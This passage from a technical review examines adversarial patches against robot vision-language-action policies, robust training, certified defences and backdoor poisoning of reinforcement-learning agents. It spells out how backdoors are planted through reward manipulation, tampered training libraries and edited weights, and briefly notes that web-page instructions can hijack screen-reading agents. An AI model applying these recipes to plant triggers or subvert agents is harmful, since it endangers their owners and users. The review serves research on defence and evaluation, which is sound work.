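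The timing tests used perturbations with ε of 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12, or about 10, 20 and 31 brightness levels, which is large enough to survive rounding. But the perturbations assign a separate value to each pixel of each frame, so the attacker has to be able to alter data in the video link or the computer.

### Patches on robot arms

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *One Patch, Many Policies*, made a patch using the weights of one robot policy, FastWAM, and then tested it unchanged on four others. The method looks for a patch that changes the network's internal signals just before the action output as much as possible, so the attacker doesn't have to decide what the robot should do wrong.

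The tests ran in LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. Liu and colleagues placed the patch in the simulated scene as a flat square 25 cm wide, so its apparent shape changed with the viewpoint and the gripper could cover it. Many patch studies instead paste the patch onto the finished camera image. The table gives the share of tasks completed, with each figure based on 400 episodes. The last column shows the result for the most damaging of three other patch positions on the simulated tabletop.

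| Policy | No patch | Random pattern under the object | Optimised patch under the object | Optimised patch elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM (used to make the patch) | 96% | 62% | 33% | 73% |
| LaWAM | 99% | 92% | 37% | 81% |
| Cosmos Policy | 99% | 86% | 39% | 75% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96% | 88% | 50% | 78% |
| π0 | 93% | 76% | 26% | 51% |

The four policies not used to make the patch still failed at least half their tasks, while a random pattern in the same place had much less effect. This is good evidence that the attack transfers between robot policies, at least in simulation. The results in the last column support the sceptics, because most of the policies completed about three-quarters of their tasks or more when the patch lay elsewhere on the table. FastWAM even did worse with a random pattern under the object than with the optimised patch in another spot.

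Liu and colleagues also moved the patch under the second of two objects that the robot had to handle. Only 7 of 300 episodes succeeded, and in 265 of the 293 failures the robot had finished with the first object. They conclude that an attacker can choose which object to protect from the robot. The figures are consistent with that conclusion, but the robot usually handles the second object last, so any late failure would usually happen after it had finished with the first. Putting the patch under the first object and counting how often the robot still managed the second would be a more convincing test.

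A coloured square of that size is easy to spot. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Han, Yao and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make patches that look like ordinary pictures but steer the robot towards a chosen action, such as staying still. OpenVLA failed 24% of the simulated tasks with no patch and 40% with an ordinary picture in view. It failed all of them under an attack with access to the model's weights, and 86% under an attack with access only to the robot's actions. Another model, π0-FAST, failed 21% with the ordinary picture and 100% under the actions-only attack.

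The attack that uses only the model's actions requires extensive access to the model. Its default setting uses 100 rounds of 2,048 queries, or 204,800 in all, and the attacker must choose the image and instruction for each one. At five answers a second, that would take more than 11 hours. The attack therefore suits someone who has a copy of the model or can query it freely, not someone who can only watch the robot. In the test that varied the query budget, the model's failure rate fell from 100% to 49% with 128 queries a round.

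In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested an attacker who sees only the first few frames of a task, makes one patch from them and cannot change it afterwards. The tasks had limits of 220 to 520 steps. When the attacker saw 10 frames, OpenVLA's failure rate in simulation ranged from 33% to 83% across four groups of tasks. With 40 frames, it ranged from 72% to 90%. The attack still needs information from inside the model, including where its attention falls. The failure rate for the group with the longest tasks also overstates the attack's effect, because OpenVLA fails 46% of those tasks without any patch, by Han and colleagues' count.

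### How practical are these attacks?

All three groups report that their patches disrupted real robots, but the firm numbers come from simulation. (Han and colleagues list some results as "physical", but they made those patches with a model trained on real footage and tested them in the simulator.) Their clearest physical result is a demonstration with a Franka robot arm that was putting a slice of bread into a basket. The arm stopped when someone placed the printed patch in view, resumed when they removed it, and stopped again when they put it back. Coincidence is therefore unlikely, but the demonstration covers only one task and gives no success rate. Liu and colleagues also printed their patches, but leave the details to a supplement.

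The strongest objection to these attacks is that an attacker usually has an easier option. Someone who can change the numbers in a robot's memory can probably send false commands to its motors, and someone who can reach its table can remove the object or cover the camera with a cloth. The control patches support this objection, since even a plain grey square causes many failures. Tiny perturbations remain useful mainly to an attacker who controls only the video link.

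A patch has advantages over a cloth because it can be disguised as a place mat or a label, the same design works on robots with unconnected owners, and the attacker can be far away when it takes effect. Making a robot fail at its task therefore looks like a realistic threat in places where strangers can leave things. There is much less evidence that a patch can make a robot carry out a complicated harmful act. Han and colleagues got the real arm only to freeze or move forward.

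Moving vehicles are harder to attack with a patch than a robot arm with a fixed camera. A sign's area in the image shrinks with the square of the distance, so a patch that fills 2% of the view at 5 metres fills 1% at 7 metres and less than 0.1% at 25. In Han and colleagues' tests with full access to OpenVLA, patches covering 2% of the image caused 77% of tasks to fail, but those covering 1% or less had only a modest effect. If a driving network had a similar threshold, a car travelling at 50 km/h would pass the patch about half a second after it became large enough to matter. Marks along the road stay in view for much longer. Huang and colleagues suggested in 2017 that paint on the road might confuse a lane-following policy, but did not test this.

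Most of these obstacles disappear when an agent operates a computer from screenshots, because a screenshot involves no lens, lighting or viewing angle. Such an agent responds to each image of the screen with clicks and keystrokes, and developers train some of these agents with reinforcement learning. Anyone who can get a picture onto the screen, as an advertisement or an email attachment, can set each of its pixels to an exact whole level. If the picture fills a tenth of the screen and the attacker changes each of its pixels by eight levels, the weighted-sum model gives the same shift as changing every pixel on the screen by 0.003, three times the size of the Atari perturbation.

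The attacker still has to guess where the picture will appear, how the website will compress it and how the agent will shrink the screenshot, but can rehearse all of this on their own computer. They also need the agent's encoder or a closely related one, so agents built on public models are the most exposed. None of the robot studies included a screen-reading agent, and their failure rates are weak evidence of how often such an attack would succeed. An attacker may not need a manipulated picture at all, because these agents also read text, and writing instructions for the agent on a web page requires no knowledge of its weights.

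## Training and certifying policies against perturbed observations

Engineers make image classifiers robust mainly through adversarial training. At each step, the training algorithm alters a batch of images with a gradient attack, then adjusts the network's weights so that the network still labels them correctly. The same method works on agents to some extent, but many agents trained this way earn less reward when nobody is attacking, and some that looked robust failed against a stronger attack.

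### Why adversarial training is harder for agents

Unlike a classifier, an agent gathers its own training data, so an attack during training also changes the data it learns from. If an attack makes a Pong agent miss every ball from the start of training, every game ends at −21 whatever the agent tries. PPO learns from the difference between the outcome and the critic's prediction, so once the critic learns to predict −21, the agent has nothing left to learn from. A much weaker attack would avoid this but might teach the agent little about strong ones.

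Schott and colleagues took a trained agent for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, and trained it further under gradient attacks of one fixed strength. Each resulting agent resisted attacks of about that strength but did poorly against much weaker or stronger ones. Drawing the strength at random during training made agents robust to a wider range of strengths. Training with their reward-preserving attack, which adjusts its strength to the state, gave still better results with α = 0.6, both under attack and without one. They tested only this robot, with three training runs per setting.

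*On the Tension between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) examines why agents trained against the strongest attacker often end up with low returns. Training improves a policy in small steps, so it can only reach a better policy if the ones in between also score well. Some of those may score well without an attacker but badly with one, which stops training under attack from getting past them. In a very small decision problem, training got stuck at a poor solution from about a third of the starting policies.

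Li and colleagues also argue that robustness and high return do not conflict in principle, because the same policy can be best with and without an attacker. Their proof covers only perturbations that leave the best action unchanged, so it excludes the attack in the three-room example, which made rooms that call for different actions look alike. Their robot experiments use the usual limit of ε on the change to each reading. This limit may allow some perturbations that change the best action, so part of the lost return could be unavoidable.

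### Making the policy less sensitive

The limit on lost return that Zhang and colleagues derived in 2020 depends on how far a false observation can move the agent's action probabilities. Their defence penalises that movement directly:

total loss = ordinary loss + κ · max over ŝ in B(s) of D( π(·|s), π(·|ŝ) )

D measures the difference between two sets of probabilities, often with the KL divergence, and κ sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose an agent moves up with probability 0.90 and down otherwise. If the worst permitted perturbation lowers the 0.90 to 0.88, the KL divergence is 0.002. A drop to 0.60 gives a divergence of 0.23, over a hundred times as much, so training concentrates on the frames where an attack would work best. The algorithm approximates the worst ŝ using a gradient search or bounds on the network's output.

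Interval arithmetic is the simplest way to compute such bounds. Suppose a unit computes 2x₁ − x₂, with x₁ = 0.5, x₂ = 0.3 and ε = 0.1. Then x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.2 and 0.4, so the result lies between 0.4 and 1.0. The program passes this interval to the next layer and continues until it has an interval for each output. No attack within the budget can push an output outside its interval, but the interval may be much too wide. For example, if two units both compute x₁ − x₂ and the next layer subtracts one from the other, the result is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats the two as unrelated and gives −0.4 to 0.4.

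RADIAL, a method from 2021, builds these bounds into the training loss. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) describes its version for PPO. If an action turned out well, RADIAL uses the lowest probability an attack could give it, and if the action turned out badly, it uses the highest. The resulting loss is at least as large as the loss under any permitted attack, so reducing it limits how high an attack can push the loss.

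Andam and colleagues point out that both methods treat each state separately. In the corridor with one fork, the smoothness penalty weights a change of action at any of the 19 harmless steps as heavily as a change at the fork. WocaR, a 2022 method, trains an extra network to estimate the worst-case return after each action and applies a larger penalty in states where a bad action would reduce the return more.

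### Training against an opponent that learns

Alternating training with a learned adversary, or ATLA, comes from Zhang and colleagues' 2021 paper. It repeats two stages:

1. The agent's weights stay fixed while the learned attacker from that paper trains against it.
2. The attacker's weights stay fixed while the agent learns to earn as much as it can under those perturbations.

This exposes the agent to whole sequences of attacks, but only from the attackers that training happens to find. It is also slow. In Andam and colleagues' tests on HalfCheetah, ATLA took about twice as long as ordinary PPO, and a version with the PA-AD attacker took nearly four times as long.

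Andam and colleagues' own method, Advis, estimates the return under attack from episodes already played without one. It uses importance sampling, which reweights data from one policy to estimate how another would do. Advis uses RADIAL's rule to compute the worst-case probability of each action the agent took. An episode's weight is the product, over its steps, of the action's worst-case probability divided by its original probability, and the estimated return is the average of weight times return. Training then raises this estimate or narrows its distance from the ordinary return.

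Suppose the agent took a good action with probability 0.5 and an attack could have lowered this to 0.4. That step multiplies the episode's weight by 0.8, and ten such steps multiply it by 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. Over a long episode, the weights can shrink to almost nothing or become huge, which makes the estimate very noisy. Advis therefore works with short stretches of an episode, starts with a small ε and raises it gradually, and uses weighted averages that vary less. With similar batch sizes, it took 1.4 times as long as ordinary PPO. The estimate is a training target rather than an exact prediction, because the worst-case probabilities for different actions may come from different false observations.

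### Detecting and repairing altered observations

A defender may prefer to keep a good policy unchanged and clean up its input. *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (Xiong, Eappen and colleagues, 2022) adds two recurrent networks in front of the policy. The detector learns to reproduce normal sequences of observations and raises an alarm if any reading differs from its reconstruction by more than a set threshold. The denoiser learns to recover the original observation from an altered one, and the policy receives the denoiser's output only after an alarm.

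Both networks learn from recordings of normal behaviour, and a program later alters those recordings to train the denoiser. A physical robot therefore never has to fall over during training, whereas with ATLA it might.

Xiong and colleagues tested the defence on five simulated robots, each with one policy trained by PPO and one by TD3, another actor-critic method. The defended policies kept 91% to 100% of their return without an attack. Under a learned attack not adapted to the defence, the PPO policy for Ant, a four-legged robot, earned a return of 558 without the defence and 4,574 with it. Under the same attack, the PPO policy for Walker2d earned −38 without the defence and only 1,393 with it. In five of the ten cases, the defended policy's lowest return across four kinds of attack was higher than an ATLA agent's, so neither approach was clearly better.

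### What robustness costs

Li and colleagues trained 17 agents with each method and reported the median one. In the table, the first number is the average return with no attack, and the second is the lowest average return under any of six attacks. The second row shows agents that trained only against the strongest attacker. BARPO, Li and colleagues' own method, combines some ordinary training with training against an attacker that changes the agent's action probabilities as much as possible rather than directly lowering its return.

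| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 3,081 / 79 | 4,662 / 336 | 5,048 / −213 | 5,381 / −3,107 |
| Strongest attacker only | 2,101 / 1,001 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 1,709 / 1,648 |
| Smoothness penalty | 3,518 / 1,286 | 4,875 / 997 | 4,780 / 1,443 | 5,367 / 2,355 |
| RADIAL | 3,254 / 993 | 2,531 / 426 | 4,739 / 1,327 | 4,358 / 2,364 |
| WocaR | 3,629 / 1,171 | 4,226 / 1,064 | 4,723 / 2,270 | 4,069 / 1,830 |
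| BARPO | 3,684 / 1,340 | 4,732 / 2,699 | 4,837 / 3,181 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

Training only against the strongest attacker reduced the normal return by 32% to 72%. BARPO reduced it by at most 7% and performed better under attack on every robot, so most of that loss came from the training method rather than from robustness itself.

Whether a defence is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. Judged by average return alone, the Ant agent trained against the strongest attacker beats the ordinary one only when more than about 44% of episodes are under attack. For BARPO, the threshold is about 6%. An owner who fears a crash more than a low average return would accept a defence at much lower attack rates.

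Andam and colleagues ran a similar comparison with many more attackers. The second number here is the worst result from 2,328 learned attackers per agent.

| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness penalty | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 | 4,903 / 3,796 |
| RADIAL | 3,487 / 859 | 3,114 / 543 | 4,054 / 4,028 |
| ATLA | 3,261 / 869 | 6,132 / 222 | 5,401 / 343 |
| ATLA with PA-AD | 3,106 / 615 | 5,781 / 1,624 | 4,294 / 1,934 |
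| WocaR | 3,317 / 596 | 6,403 / 185 | 5,666 / −89 |
| Advis | 2,600 / 1,569 | 4,627 / 2,155 | 4,781 / 4,111 |

Advis has the best worst-case return on all three robots, but its lead over RADIAL on HalfCheetah is much smaller than the variation in either figure. Without an attack, its return on Hopper was 27% lower than the smoothness penalty's. On Walker2d, the smoothness penalty had a higher average return than Advis against the strongest 3% to 10% of attackers, and Advis led only against the very strongest.

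The two studies' results for the older methods differ, so a ranking from any one study is weak evidence of which defence is best. On HalfCheetah, WocaR came second in Li and colleagues' comparison and last in Andam and colleagues', while RADIAL scored 1,327 in the former and 4,028 in the latter. The attackers are only one possible reason for the difference, because Andam and colleagues also rewrote the code, used a newer version of the simulator and tested WocaR without the additional smoothness loss that earlier work had used. They also used the full set of attackers both to choose each method's settings and to report its score, which probably makes all the methods look slightly better than they are.

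### How to judge a claim of robustness

A claim of robustness needs a series of tests, from no attack up to one designed for the defence. Li and colleagues' results for Walker2d show why:

| Test | Ordinary PPO | Smoothness penalty | BARPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 4,662 | 4,875 | 4,732 |
| Random noise | 4,628 | 4,907 | 4,718 |
| Gradient attack: largest change of action | 4,507 | 4,833 | 4,750 |
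| Attack on the lowest estimated value | 1,062 | 2,775 | 4,646 |
| Learned attack | 719 | 3,356 | 4,285 |
| PA-AD | 336 | 997 | 2,699 |

The agent trained with the smoothness penalty lost less than 1% of its return under the gradient attack, but 31% under the learned attack and 80% under PA-AD. Testing it with the gradient attack alone would have made it seem nearly invulnerable. The ordinary agent lost only 3% under the gradient attack, so that attack was too weak to show whether the penalty worked.

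The return without an attack is also essential, because an agent that performs poorly without an attack may lose little under one. The Ant agent trained only against the strongest attacker lost just 4% of its return under attack, but its return without an attack was only a third of the ordinary agent's. Testing with random noise shows whether the agent is fragile to any disturbance or only to those an attacker chooses.

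A learned attacker trains against the defended policy, so it adapts to any defence built into the weights. A separate detector needs its own test, in which the attacker tries to fool both the detector and the policy. Xiong and colleagues ran this test, and the agent's returns changed by between −28% and +63% compared with the original attack. The return rose in more than half of the 40 tests. An attacker who knows about the defence can always use the original attack instead, so the attacks that raised the return were not the strongest available. Xiong and colleagues take the increases as a sign that attacking both parts at once is difficult, but the results don't show how the defence would hold up against a competent attacker who knew about it.

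The strength of a learned attack also depends on its settings, such as the learning rate. Andam and colleagues trained 432 versions of PA-AD against each of six defended agents and found little overlap among the most damaging 5% for each. An attacker tuned on one agent may therefore be weak against another and make that agent look more robust than it is. Averages across attackers can also mislead. In one comparison of five agents, the one with the best average failed catastrophically against a few attackers, while another had no such failures. Testing six methods this thoroughly took about 8,300 processor-hours per robot, which helps explain why earlier work typically used 30 to 200 attackers.

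In *RoAd-RL*, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) tested defences that alter the observation before it reaches the policy. Their benchmark covers six agents, trained with DQN, PPO and SAC (another actor-critic method) to land a simulated spacecraft or drive on a simulated motorway. A score of 1 means that the agent's average performance over five values of ε from 0 to 0.05 matched its performance with no attack and no defence.

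Some defences did more harm than the attacks. Under FGSM, the DQN lander scored 0.79 with no defence and −2.02 with a detector that replaces suspicious observations with the last one it accepted. Averaging the last three observations was the best defence for the SAC lander, raising its score under PGD from 0.59 to 0.75. But it cut the SAC driver's score under FGSM from 1.00 to 0.54, although the attack alone had done no harm. Mohan and colleagues describe averaging as consistently strong in their abstract, which doesn't fit this result. Xiong and colleagues' detector did not cause such losses on their robots, so crude detectors, rather than detection itself, seem to cause the damage.

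The PPO driver scored exactly 1.000 under every combination of attack and defence, possibly because it had learned to act the same way whatever it saw. The benchmark includes only three gradient attacks, none of them learned or adapted to the defences, so bad results are stronger evidence that a defence fails than good results are that it works.

### Proving that an action cannot change

A defence that withstands every attack tested may still fail against a stronger attack. A certificate proves that no perturbation within a stated budget, however strong the attack that finds it, can change an action or lower the return below a stated value.

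Interval bounds can certify a single action. If the Q-value of moving up stays between 0.8 and 1.0 under every permitted perturbation of a frame, and no other action's Q-value can exceed 0.7, then a DQN agent will still move up under any of those perturbations. If the intervals overlap, the action is not certified, although it may still be safe.

*Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) reviews the main ways of certifying agents. CARRL, from 2020, assumes that the true observation lies within ε of the one it received, and uses the bounds to choose the action whose lowest possible Q-value is highest. Suppose the network's Q-value for moving up is 0.9, with a range of 0.4 to 1.0, and its Q-value for staying put is 0.7, with a range of 0.6 to 0.8. An ordinary DQN agent would move up, but CARRL would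 stay put because 0.6 is higher than 0.4. If nobody is attacking, this choice gives up 0.2 by the network's estimate. CARRL's guarantee also applies only to that estimate, which may be wrong about the game.

An agent described as certified may have proofs for only some frames. Korkmaz (2021), in *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies*, attacked Atari agents trained with the smoothness penalty, which the paper describes as certified for changes of up to 1/255 per pixel. A Carlini–Wagner attack found perturbations below that limit that changed the agents' preferred actions. A valid proof for a frame would rule out such perturbations, so the affected frames probably had no proof. Korkmaz measured changed actions rather than lost return. The training reduced the agents' vulnerability but also changed its form, since the perturbations that worked on the defended agents consisted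 more of broad, gradual patterns than of fine detail.

### Randomised smoothing

Interval bounds tend to become very loose in large networks, but randomised smoothing only requires running the network many times. Before each action, it makes many copies of the observation, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in each copy, and runs the policy on each copy. The agent takes the action that the policy selects most often.

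An attacker who alters the observation shifts the centre of this cloud of noisy copies. If the shift is small compared with the noise, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the vote cannot change much. The worst case is a flat boundary between the copies that vote for the winner and those that don't, with the attacker pushing straight towards it. If the winner's share is p and the shift has ℓ2 size d, the share can fall at most to

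Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For a winner with share p₁ and a runner-up with share p₂, the action cannot change as long as d is less than

R = (σ/2) [ Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) ]

Suppose σ is 0.1 and the vote is 90% for moving up and 10% for moving down. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.2816 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.2816, so

R = 0.05 × 2.5632 = 0.128

An attacker with this budget can change a single pixel by 0.128, or about 33 brightness levels. If the change is spread evenly over the 28,224 numbers in a Pong agent's input, each can change by 0.128/√28,224 = 0.128/168, or about 0.0008. The perturbation of 0.001 per pixel that halved many Atari scores has an ℓ2 size of 0.168, which is larger than 0.128, so this certificate does not cover it.

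More noise can reduce the radius. If doubling σ to 0.2 narrows the vote to 70% to 30%, the radius falls to 0.105. Even noise of 0.1 is a lot for an ordinary policy. Kos and Song's Pong agent played badly with random changes of up to 0.05, so a smoothed agent usually needs training with noise before its votes are useful.

CROP, a 2022 framework, certifies actions similarly but averages the Q-values over the noisy copies instead of counting votes. It computes the radius from the gap between the two highest averages.

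### From certified actions to a certified return

If every action in an episode has a certificate, the attacker cannot change the course of the game, and the return is the same as without an attack. If a single step has no certificate, the attacker may be able to send the agent into states it would not otherwise have visited, and these need certificates too. CROP can search the tree of possible games and report the lowest return it finds. With two possible actions at each of ten uncertified steps, the tree already has up to 1,024 branches.

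Policy smoothing, which Kumar and colleagues proposed in 2021, certifies whole episodes. The agent plays with fresh noise on every observation, and the attacker has one ℓ2 budget for the episode, which they can divide between steps as the game unfolds. Kumar and colleagues proved that the bound can be computed by considering only an attacker who uses the whole budget on a single number in the first observation. The formula for votes then applies to whole games. If the noisy agent wins 90% of its games with σ = 0.1, it will still win at least Φ(1.2816 − 1), or 61%, against an attacker with a total budget of 0.1.

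An attacker who spreads this total ℓ2 budget of 0.128 evenly over 1,000 decisions can change each observation by only 0.004 in ℓ2 norm, or about 0.00002 for each of its 28,224 numbers. A return certificate is therefore most useful against brief attacks, or for agents that observe a few numbers rather than images.

Both methods can bound the average return, which may hide rare disasters. Li and colleagues' 2026 work on certificates instead bounds a measure that counts variation against the agent:

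U = (1/β) log E[ exp(β × return) ], with β < 0

For small β, U is roughly the average return plus β/2 times the variance of the return. An agent that always earns 10 has U = 10. An agent that earns 0 or 20 with equal probability has the same average, but with β = −0.1 its U is 5.7.

To bound the lowest U that an attacker could cause, Li and colleagues consider every distribution of episodes within a certain distance of the normal one. This set includes every distribution the attacker can produce, along with others, so the lowest U in the set is a safe lower bound. An attack of size ε can shift the distribution by a total variation distance of at most 2Φ(ε/2σ) − 1. When ε equals the noise σ, the attacker can move at most 38% of the probability from good episodes to bad ones. When ε is four times σ, the limit rises to 95%, and the certificate can guarantee little more than the worst possible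 return. Their spacecraft experiments used σ = 0.05 and attacks of size up to 1, so the larger attacks are far too large for a strong guarantee.

They found that agents trained to avoid risk generally had higher certified bounds, even when the bounds were for average return. Their machine-maintenance problem suggests why. A repair costs 2, but letting a machine reach its worst condition costs 5. A cautious agent repairs early, so a slightly false reading of the machine's condition is less likely to change its decision. Too much caution lowered the bounds again, because the agent repaired machines that would have been fine.

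### What a certificate leaves uncovered

A certificate covers only the perturbations in its budget. Turning 30 pixels from black to white, enough to draw a small fake ball in Pong, is a perturbation with an ℓ2 size of √30, or about 5.5. That is 43 times the radius in the smoothing example. An adversarial patch on a robot's table is larger still. Li and colleagues' bounds also do not directly cover a limit on the change to each pixel, the most common budget in attack research. A defender can convert such a limit to an ℓ2 budget, but for images that budget is usually too large to certify.

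The proofs based on noise apply only to the noisy agent, so an owner who removes the noise to improve play loses the guarantee. The proofs also rely on a finite number of samples, so their certificates hold only at a chosen confidence level, which Li and colleagues set at 99%. If an agent certified each of 1,000 frames separately at that level, up to ten certificates could be wrong on average. Li and colleagues' return bound also assumes that the attacker alters only the first observation, as in Kumar and colleagues' reduction, but they do not prove that this is the worst case for their risk-averse measure.

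An action certificate doesn't show that the action is good. An agent that always moves up has a perfect certificate for every frame but loses nearly every point. A return certificate measures performance, but only in the environment that produced the sampled episodes. If a robot's floor is more slippery than the simulator's, the return can fall below the certified value even without an attacker.

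## Poisoned training data and hidden triggers

Robust training and certificates assume that the owner trained the agent on genuine data. An attacker who can corrupt the training can plant a weakness instead of searching for one afterwards.

Poisoning means corrupting what an agent learns from, such as its observations, its rewards or the choices of human raters. Some poisoning makes the agent play badly, as in Behzadan and Munir's attack on a Pong agent during its training. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a pattern chosen by the attacker, called the trigger. Poisoning is the usual way to plant a backdoor, but an attacker can also edit the network's weights.

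A backdoor is a weakness that someone deliberately puts into a network, unlike the existing sensitivity that an adversarial example exploits. *TrojDRL* (Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, 2019) formalizes this difference by requiring that the trigger barely change the return of a normally trained agent. A fake ball in Pong would fail this condition because it could mislead any agent. Once the backdoor is in place, the attacker needs no gradients or surrogate model to use it, and the same trigger works on every copy of the agent.

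### What takes the place of a label

An attacker might plant a backdoor in a road sign classifier by adding a small yellow square to a few training images and changing their labels to "speed limit". The network still learns to recognise ordinary signs, but it also learns to associate the square with that label. It may then classify a stop sign with a yellow square on it as a speed limit sign.

An agent's training data has no labels, so Kiourti and colleagues altered the reward instead. Their trigger was a 3×3 patch in the top left corner of the latest Atari frame. When the patch was present, the agent received +1 for taking the attacker's target action and −1 for anything else.

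The penalties matter as much as the rewards, because if every step with a trigger earned +1, an actor-critic agent's critic would learn to predict +1 and the target action would have no advantage. In the stronger version of the attack, the attacker also overrides the agent's choices, forcing the target action in half of these steps and a different action in the other half. If we ignore later rewards, the critic then predicts 0, so the target action has an advantage of +1 and the other actions have an advantage of −1.

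This stronger attacker could be a company the owner hired to train the agent. A weaker attacker, who supplies only the training environment, can change the observations and rewards but not the actions. Altering 20,000 of 80 million training states, or 0.025%, was enough to plant a target action.

In *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, Vyas, Caron and colleagues (2025) later measured the attack on six Atari games. Without the trigger, the agents kept 76% to 99% of the normal return. When the trigger was present, they took the target action at least about 99% of the time in three games, but only 27% to 33% of the time in the other three. The 27% was in Breakout, where it is close to chance because the game has four actions. The return there still fell by 53%, so the trigger seems to have disrupted the agent's play without controlling it.

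Reward replaces the label only in agents that learn by maximising reward. *TrojanTO* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, 2025) attacked models that learn to predict the recorded action at each step in a fixed set of episodes. Changing the rewards made no difference to the backdoor, because the recorded action already serves as a label. The attack modified pretrained models without access to the original training set, using poisoned episodes amounting to 0.3% of the data.

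### Why a fixed reward can fail

Suppose the exit of the corridor with one fork is worth 5 instead of 1, and an attacker wants the agent to turn right, into the dead end, whenever it sees a trigger at the fork. With TrojDRL's rewards, turning right gives a total reward of 1. Turning left gives −1 immediately but leads to the exit eight steps later, for a total of −1 + 0.99⁸ × 5, or about 3.6. The agent therefore learns to ignore the trigger.

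A larger bonus would work in this corridor, but in *SleeperNets*, Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024) constructed two problems in which no fixed reward makes the attack both effective and hard to notice. In one, the agent never learns the target action. In the other, it learns to take a slower route to collect more bonuses, so its ordinary performance suffers.

Their solution is to cancel the future. If the agent takes action a in a state with a trigger and arrives in state s′, the attacker sets the reward to

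r = (1 if a is the target action, otherwise 0) − γV(s′)

The Bellman equation adds γV(s′) back, so only the 1 or 0 remains. In the corridor, turning left is now worth 0 − 4.6 + 4.6 = 0 and turning right is worth 1. A second correction to the reward, made at the step before the trigger, keeps the planted rewards from changing the value of ordinary states. Rathbun and colleagues prove that the optimal policy for this altered problem always takes the target action when the trigger is present and is also optimal for the original problem.

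The proof requires that the trigger never occurs naturally, that the attacker knows V, and that training finds the best policy. In practice, the attacker estimates V from each finished episode before the agent learns from it, so the attacker needs access to the machine where the agent trains. Rathbun and colleagues altered less than 0.05% of the training data. They report higher attack success than earlier methods in six environments, including driving and stock trading, while preserving the agent's returns when the trigger is absent.

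*UNIDOOR* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) instead adjusts the reward by trial and error. The attacker can alter the agent's observations and stored experience but doesn't need to know its training algorithm or network design. The attack begins once the agent has started to learn its real task. It raises the planted reward if the agent ignores the trigger and lowers it if ordinary performance suffers. The table compares this method with fixed rules from earlier work, with results averaged over 13 combinations of task and algorithm. An ordinary performance of 1 means the agent reached the task's target score.

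| Reward for the target action | Ordinary performance | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| The smallest positive reward in the task | 0.98 | 0.30 |
| +1, with −1 for other actions | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| The usual reward plus 10 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Adjusted during training (UNIDOOR) | 0.94 | 0.85 |

Small rewards often fail to plant the backdoor, and large ones interfere with the agent's task. The comparison covers only the reward rules from earlier attacks, not the complete attacks, and it does not include SleeperNets.

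UNIDOOR also altered far more of the training data than TrojDRL did. The tests on poisoning frequency changed one step in every 16 to 64 once the attack had begun, or about 1.6% to 6.3%, at least 60 times TrojDRL's share. For the simulated robots, the target actions were all extreme, such as full torque on every joint. In preliminary tests on their own models, Dai and colleagues planted extreme actions with success rates of at least 99%, while a fixed random action succeeded only 24% to 42% of the time. UNIDOOR's success rates may therefore overstate how precisely an attacker could control a robot.

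### Tampered components and edited weights

All of these attackers interfere with a particular agent's training. Vyas and colleagues studied two attackers who never touch the victim's own training code.

The first attacker tampers with a software library. Many training programs use a rollout buffer, a component that stores the agent's recent experience until the next update. Vyas and colleagues replaced it with a version that checks for a white patch in the corner of the image and changes rewards and observations to plant a backdoor. Anyone who trains an agent with the altered library gets an agent with the backdoor, even if they start from random weights or change the network's design. The attacker still has to get the altered code into a library that other people use. This has happened with other malicious code, such as a fake package called torchtriton that installers downloaded instead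 of the genuine one.

The second attacker edits the weights of a finished policy and needs no training data. The edit turns one unit in each layer into part of a switch. The first unit responds only to the trigger's pixels. For example, a ReLU unit that adds up nine pixel values and subtracts 8.5 outputs 0.5 if all nine are white, but 0 if any are black. When the first unit is active, the others carry its signal to the output and make the policy choose the target action. The switch stays off in ordinary play, so the policy behaves like the original network with those few units removed.

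The table gives three percentages for each attack: the share of normal return that the agent kept without the trigger, the share it lost with the trigger, and how often it took the target action when the trigger was present.

| Game | TrojDRL | Tampered buffer | Edited weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 99 / 88 / 99 | 100 / 100 / 97 | 100 / 100 / 99 |
| Breakout | 95 / 53 / 27 | 98 / 41 / 30 | 100 / 99 / 100 |
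| Qbert | 78 / 75 / 33 | 90 / 71 / 31 | 85 / 100 / 100 |
| Space Invaders | 95 / 73 / 27 | 98 / 78 / 23 | 100 / 73 / 100 |
| Seaquest | 76 / 98 / 99 | 76 / 99 / 97 | 87 / 98 / 100 |
| Beam Rider | 90 / 93 / 100 | 91 / 92 / 100 | 94 / 76 / 100 |

The tampered buffer predictably performs much like TrojDRL, because it plants the backdoor in a similar way. Editing the weights gives much more reliable control because it doesn't depend on the agent learning anything. In Space Invaders, though, perfect control reduced the agent's return no more than TrojDRL's poor control did. The harm depends on which action the attacker chooses, when they choose it, and how often the agent carries it out.

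### Adding a backdoor through further training

An attacker can also download a finished agent, train it further on poisoned experience and publish the result. This is often harder than poisoning the original training. On six simple control tasks, the UNIDOOR attack succeeded 75% of the time with finished agents, about ten percentage points less than with new ones. This is probably because networks become less able to learn new things after long training, a problem called loss of plasticity.

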